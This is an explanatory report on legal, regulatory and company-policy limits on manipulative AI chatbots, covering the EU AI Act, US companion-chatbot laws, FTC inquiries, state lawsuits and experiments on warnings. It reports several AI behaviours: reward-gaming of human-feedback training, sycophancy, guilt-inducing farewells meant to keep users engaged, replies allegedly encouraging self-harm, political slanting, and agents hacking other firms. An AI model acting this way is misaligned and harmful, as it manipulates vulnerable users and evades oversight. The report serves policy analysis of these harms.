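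*Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of dependence among young adults, suggests that how often people turn to a chatbot, and how this changes over time, may be better signs of dependence than session length. A provider that reports stable session lengths could therefore miss users who have gone from opening the app once a day to twenty times a day. The study also found that existing questionnaires on AI dependence didn't match participants' own accounts.

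Outside auditors have even less access to the reward signal. Sharma and colleagues were able to test one directly, using a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people will like and whose scores can serve as the reward signal in training. They wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over a user's judgement, generated up to 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to select the highest-scoring one. If the model scored disempowering answers higher, they would have made up a larger share of the selected answers as the number of options grew. That share hardly rose or fell.

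So this reward signal did not discourage Claude from taking over people's decisions, though it did not strongly encourage it either. The prompts were artificial, and the result applies to one preference model at one company. Still, a provider could have used this kind of check to spot a problem before training began, without involving new users or waiting for them to feel regret. Outsiders would need access to the company's preference model to repeat it.

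A provider can miss exploitation even with internal data. OpenAI's A/B results for its sycophantic update looked good. Providers would learn more by breaking down such results by signs of vulnerability, collecting ratings weeks later, and tracking the income from each group of users. If a provider found that its most distressed customers were also its most profitable, it would have a clear reason to investigate, even though an outsider testing the same chatbot might see only friendly replies.

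## What law, warnings and company rules do to limit exploitation

Regulators and courts can demand records that outside auditors never see, such as A/B test results and revenue from each type of user, but they can act only if they show that a provider broke a specific rule. Legislators wrote most of these rules for other products or for the most serious cases, so they don't cover much of the behaviour researchers have measured.

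### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The EU's AI Act has prohibited harmful manipulation by AI since 2 February 2025. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But a system is banned only if it meets all of several conditions, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* explain the conditions for two bans. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits companies from marketing, supplying or using an AI system that employs subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if these materially distort someone's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. For this ban, material distortion means appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision, leading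 to a choice they would not otherwise have made. Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires material distortion and actual or reasonably likely significant harm, but the regulator doesn't have to show that the person's ability to decide was impaired.

The guidelines don't bind courts. The table gives one reading of how they would apply to practices that researchers have tested.

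| Practice | Material distortion | Significant harm |
|---|---|---|
| A therapy chatbot encourages a vulnerable user to take drugs | Likely | Likely |
| An assistant promotes a payday loan to someone in distress | Likely | Likely |
| A companion pleads with an adult not to log off | Possible | Unlikely, unless dependence develops |
| A shopping assistant talks someone into a sponsored book | Likely | Very unlikely |
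| An assistant slips political remarks into other conversations | Doubtful, given the tiny measured effect | Hard to establish |

A regulator doesn't have to prove that anyone intended the manipulation. The Commission's examples include a system that learns manipulative techniques because they "game" training on human feedback, which Williams and colleagues observed in simulation. However, the ban does not cover incidental manipulation if the provider has taken appropriate precautions. That could be a large gap, because safety training and filtering only partly fixed the problem in those simulations. A provider might take precautions that look appropriate and still release a model that targets a few vulnerable users.

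Article 5's harm threshold excludes most commercial steering. The number of people affected helps determine whether harm is significant, but the effect on each person must also be significant, so a chatbot that costs ten million people €2 each is probably outside Article 5. EU consumer law covers more of this steering, because a regulator only has to show that a practice is likely to change the average consumer's decision about a purchase. Consumer law also prohibits search results that hide paid placement, and a chatbot's list of recommended products may well count as search results.

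Article 5(1)(b) does not cover loneliness, because anyone can be lonely, so a case about lonely users of a companion app would have to rely on Article 5(1)(a). The Commission's examples suggest that a companion app may break the law if it uses emotional cues to make people dependent, with suicidal behaviour as a possible result. They also suggest that an app can use a human-like manner to keep people more engaged without breaking the law, if serious harm or unhealthy dependence is unlikely. The studies of farewells measured minutes and messages, which would not be enough for a regulator to tell the two kinds of app apart.

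The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026). According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, the amendment added two prohibitions and gave the Commission's AI Office new enforcement powers. However, the first big investigations of AI providers may have little to do with manipulation. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the expected cases against OpenAI and Anthropic concern AI agents that hacked other firms.

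Greater access to data may prove more useful than the ban. BNN Bloomberg's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026) reports that on 31 August 2026 the EU made ChatGPT the first AI chatbot on its list of digital services that face tougher scrutiny. Under the Digital Services Act, companies on this list must assess the risks their services pose to elections and to users' well-being, pay for yearly independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. These duties normally begin four months after a listing. If researchers can use the data to measure exposure rates, they will fill a gap that has limited almost every study so far.

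### Political messages

A separate EU law, Regulation 2024/900, has applied to political advertising since October 2025. It requires a label and the sponsor's name on every political ad, restricts the use of personal data for targeting, and bars sponsors from outside the EU in the three months before a vote.

The law would clearly cover a party that paid for a favourable mention in a chatbot's answers, but it may not cover a provider that slants its own assistant. Its definition of political advertising includes in-house work and messages that are likely and designed to influence a vote, so a regulator would have to prove that the slant was designed to do that. This would be difficult in a case like Grok's, where the company blamed an unauthorised edit, and even harder if the slant came from training and nobody had intended it. The law also does little about planted sources, because a covert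 propagandist won't label a page as foreign advertising and a provider whose assistant cites the page usually hasn't been paid to do so.

### Why "this is an AI" is not enough

New York and California have laws specifically for companion chatbots. New York's, in force since November 2025, requires operators to tell users that they are not talking to a human at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if it continues. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires a notice if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human. It also requires operators to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. Both laws require a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. New York's attorney general enforces its law, while SB 243 lets injured users sue without waiting for a regulator (Mills, 2026, *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint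 and New EU Rules*).

These notices protect people who would otherwise mistake the chatbot for a person, but most users of companion apps already know they are talking to software. A reminder after three hours also comes too late for someone who tries to leave after 15 minutes and gets a plea to stay. An early draft of SB 243 would have restricted unpredictable rewards and other features that encourage excessive use, but legislators removed that provision.

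Experiments also suggest that knowing a message came from an AI does little to weaken its effect. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a test with over 1,500 Americans in which policy messages shifted opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average. Labels attributing the messages to an AI or a human expert made no difference, although most participants believed the labels. *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025) describes research in which the effect of a conversation likewise didn't depend on whether people thought they were talking to a machine. This makes sense, because a user who knows that an assistant is software still doesn't know who pays for its recommendations or what evidence it has left out.

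The EU's proposed KIDS Act would regulate chatbot design more directly. The Commission's draft of 17 September 2026 would require providers of chatbots open to minors to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). It would also prohibit chatbots from reusing what a minor said in earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. The draft addresses many of the tactics that notices don't address, but it protects only minors and is not yet law. Roeingh also points out that it does not expressly cover training, where a chatbot may learn to be excessively agreeable.

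### What an American regulator would have to prove

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive or unfair business practices even if no law mentions chatbots. To prove deception, it must show that a claim, omission or practice is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. Undisclosed commissions fit this test well, and selling advertisers influence over a chatbot's answers after promising users that the answers were free of it would fit even better.

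Under the separate test for unfairness, a practice must cause or be likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that outweighs the benefits to consumers or competition. Unlike Article 5, this test can cover a small harm to many people. A guilt-inducing farewell would still be a difficult case. The provider would argue that users can close the app at any time and that many enjoy an affectionate companion, and the FTC would need evidence that users were worse off.

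In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, xAI and the owner of Character.AI, to explain how their companion chatbots work, including how the companies make money from engagement, design characters and test for harm to children. The inquiry is a study, and the FTC is not accusing anyone in it of breaking the law. The answers could link a chatbot's behaviour to the income it produces.

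So far, data protection law has been easier to enforce against companion apps than the ban on manipulation. Mills reports that Italy fined Replika €5 million under the EU's data protection rules, partly over its age checks. A regulator can establish that an app failed to check users' ages without deciding whether the app made anyone dependent.

### The state lawsuits

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main charge is that the company made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. The states also cite sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that OpenAI set out to manipulate users, raise engagement and build dependency. The same outside lawyers worked on all eight suits, and long passages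 are identical, so the suits repeat one theory and do not count as eight independent findings.

The emphasis on safety claims is probably deliberate. A state that sues over them has to show that OpenAI's public statements were misleading, which is usually easier than showing that a chatbot's flattery caused a particular death.

OpenAI replies that it has built protections for children and wants rules for the whole industry, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). It also says that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on it. But a low average doesn't rule out a serious problem among some teenagers. If 95% of them spent 10 minutes a day on ChatGPT and 5% spent 100, the average would be 14.5 minutes.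 Common Sense Media also questioned whether OpenAI knows which of its users are teenagers.

All the incidents in the suits may date from before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The states say it is far from clear that the current version is less dangerous, and Common Sense Media found that some of its protections don't work as intended. Even if all the protections worked, OpenAI could still be liable for earlier harm or misleading claims.

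The allegation that OpenAI deliberately set out to make users dependent remains unproved. The internal debate over the sycophantic update to GPT-4o shows that return visits influenced a release, but not that anyone wanted users to become dependent. Pre-trial disclosure could settle much of the question, because lawyers can ask for internal messages and test results.

Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026 and has since released passages of the suit that it had blacked out. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, describes conversations from 2025 in which chatbots allegedly told users to starve themselves or encouraged self-harm. According to the suit, some of the users were children, but it does not give their ages, and the circumstances of the conversations are unclear. These examples are better evidence of dangerous replies than of design for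 engagement, since insulting a user and telling them to jump off a bridge would not obviously help to keep them as a customer. The company has restricted open-ended chats for minors and added tools for users in crisis. Oberoi could not reproduce the behaviour, but one journalist's test long after the conversations is weak evidence that it has stopped.

Florida sued OpenAI in June, and *Oregon is the latest state to sue OpenAI over child safety* (Campbell, 2026) reports another suit in November. Chatbot companies may find it harder than social networks did to have such cases dismissed. Section 230, an American law, generally protects online services from liability for what their users post. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that courts have rejected this defence for chatbots, whose replies are not posts by other users. These rulings let cases go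 ahead but don't establish fault, and neither do Character.AI's settlements with bereaved families. Settlements can still change products. In August 2026, Meta agreed to stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram as part of an $18 billion deal with nearly every state.

### Do warnings work?

Warnings that explain how a chatbot might mislead people seem to help more than labels that say it is an AI. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested such a warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. GPT-4.1 argued about housing policy in the first experiment, and Grok 4.5 argued about one of 15 political questions in the second. If participants had a clear view, the chatbot argued against it. Before the conversation, a randomly chosen group read a short text explaining that people can prompt language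 models to persuade, and that the models may emphasise one side of an issue.

The warning reduced the change in opinion by 48%, with a 95% interval of 37% to 60%. Some participants in the second experiment also learned which side the chatbot would argue for, but this made no detectable difference. The warning didn't significantly lower trust in AI in general.

The headline figure of "about half" is less certain than its interval suggests. Without a warning, opinions moved by an average of 8.4 points. When Orchinik and Rand averaged the reductions in points instead of percentages, the warning prevented 2.1 points of movement, or about a quarter. The two methods weight studies and topics differently, so the benefit may be anywhere between a quarter and a half. The warning may have blocked a larger share of the actual persuasion than either figure implies, because some of the movement may not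 have been persuasion. People who give an extreme answer often give a milder one when asked again, and a warning can't prevent that.

Participants also read the warning just before a conversation that was certain to contain persuasion. An ordinary user might see it once, when opening an account, and then use the assistant for a year. A general warning may not come to mind when persuasion appears in a conversation about something else. The psychologist Jacob Teeny, quoted in Science News, imagines a user asking about dinner and hearing that a dish is Kamala Harris's favourite. The result also may not apply to shopping, since the warning and labels in the experiment by Salvi and colleagues had no significant effect on which books people chose.

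A warning can also make people resist a chatbot that is right. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Over three exchanges, GPT-4.1 tried to change their minds, under instructions not to make up evidence. Some participants first read a warning that the model's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. A stronger version of the warning added facts about Sam Altman's donations and remarks, and a photograph of him with either Donald Trump or the Democrat Nancy Pelosi.

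| Message before the conversation | Average fall in agreement with the mistaken belief (scale of 0–4) | Reduction in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | – |
| The model leans towards the other party | 0.93 | 23% |
| The same, with details about Altman | 0.86 | 28% |

After the strongest message, 22.1% of people fully reversed their view, compared with 34.4% of those who saw no message. Those who saw the strongest message also wrote and argued more, which suggests that they were defending their side and hadn't simply stopped listening.

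A fourth group read only that AI systems may still be biased despite efforts to balance them, and this warning had no detectable effect. Orchinik and Rand's general warning did work, perhaps because it mentioned an intention to persuade, although the studies also used different topics and chatbots. If mentioning that intention made the difference, a useful warning should tell people how someone might use the chatbot to influence them, not just that it can be wrong.

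The Altman details also show how easily a political campaign could exploit distrust. The researchers could present Altman as an ally of either party using only true facts and real photographs. A politician who expects chatbots to contradict him could present Altman as an ally of the opposing party, which would make the politician's supporters harder to correct.

### Company rules and who can check them

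Providers also set their own rules, which can cover behaviour that no law prohibits. OpenAI publishes a description of how its models should behave, called the Model Spec. Since it was rewritten in October 2026, it has been based on five values, including honesty and transparency, human agency, and faithfulness to what people intend. These values discourage manipulation, but they are hard to audit because reasonable people will disagree about which replies respect them. A narrow promise, such as showing ads only below the answer, is much easier to test.

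Companies also differ on politics and advertising. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies prohibit political campaigning and lobbying. Anthropic relaxed a similar ban in September 2025, and its rules now focus on deception, election disruption and voter targeting. OpenAI sells ads, while Anthropic promised in February 2026 to keep Claude ad-free.

| Company rule | What an outsider can check | What only the company can see |
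|---|---|---|
| OpenAI keeps ads separate from answers and labels them | The layout, from screenshots | Planned changes |
| Ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers | Large differences, by repeating the same questions | Small biases and any instructions behind them |
| Claude has no ads | Whether ads appear | Whether a business deal affects its answers |
| Campaigns may not use ChatGPT | Whether it refuses an obvious request | Which accounts belong to campaigns |
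| OpenAI cares less about time spent than about users' goals | Very little | Reward signals and the reasons for choosing a model |
| xAI publishes Grok's system prompts | Changes in the published text | Whether Grok receives exactly that text |
| Character.AI restricts open-ended chats for minors | What happens to an account with a child's age | How many children pass as adults |

The ban on campaigning appears to be weakly enforced in the models themselves, since almost all of those that Chen and colleagues tested, including OpenAI's, argued about politics when asked.

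In the United States, the FTC and the states can treat a company's broken public promise as deception. This helps hold companies to their promises, but it also gives them a reason to promise little, because a provider that says nothing about engagement is harder to sue for misleading people about it.

### The case against broad rules

Some of the techniques that worry regulators also do good. Stafford's *Language models are persuasive* calls the models' persuasiveness a good thing, and the conversations that led people away from false conspiracy theories support that view. A ban on chatbots that change political beliefs would stop these conversations too. In the United States, such a ban would also face constitutional protection for speech.

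The Commission's guidelines try to avoid this problem by exempting lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims and gives people accurate information they can assess. The exemption for harmless manipulation is more debatable. For example, the guidelines allow a therapeutic chatbot to use subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking, because this is unlikely to cause significant harm. Anyone who thinks secretly bypassing a person's judgement is wrong in itself will find that too permissive, but a rule without a harm threshold could affect much ordinary advertising and health advice.

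Broad duties can also make companies withdraw a service. Google and Meta stopped carrying political ads in the EU in response to the new advertising rules. Both honest and dishonest campaigns lost those channels, and small parties may be hurt most.

Rules on companionship raise a similar difficulty. Roeingh points out that the comfort a companion gives a lonely teenager is hard to separate from attachment that might become dependency, and that the same design can affect a ten-year-old and a seventeen-year-old differently. Memory can deepen the attachment, but a chatbot that forgets what a child said about suicide the previous evening may miss a serious danger. The proposed KIDS Act has its safety exception for this reason. The exception makes sense, but the provider will have to decide which memories are necessary for safety.

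Narrower rules could avoid some of these problems. A regulator could ban chatbots from appealing to guilt after a user says goodbye. This would not require deciding when affection becomes dependency, and an auditor could test compliance by sending a chatbot a few hundred farewells. Even this rule would need an exception for users who have just talked about suicide, because the chatbot should ask whether they are safe before the conversation ends.
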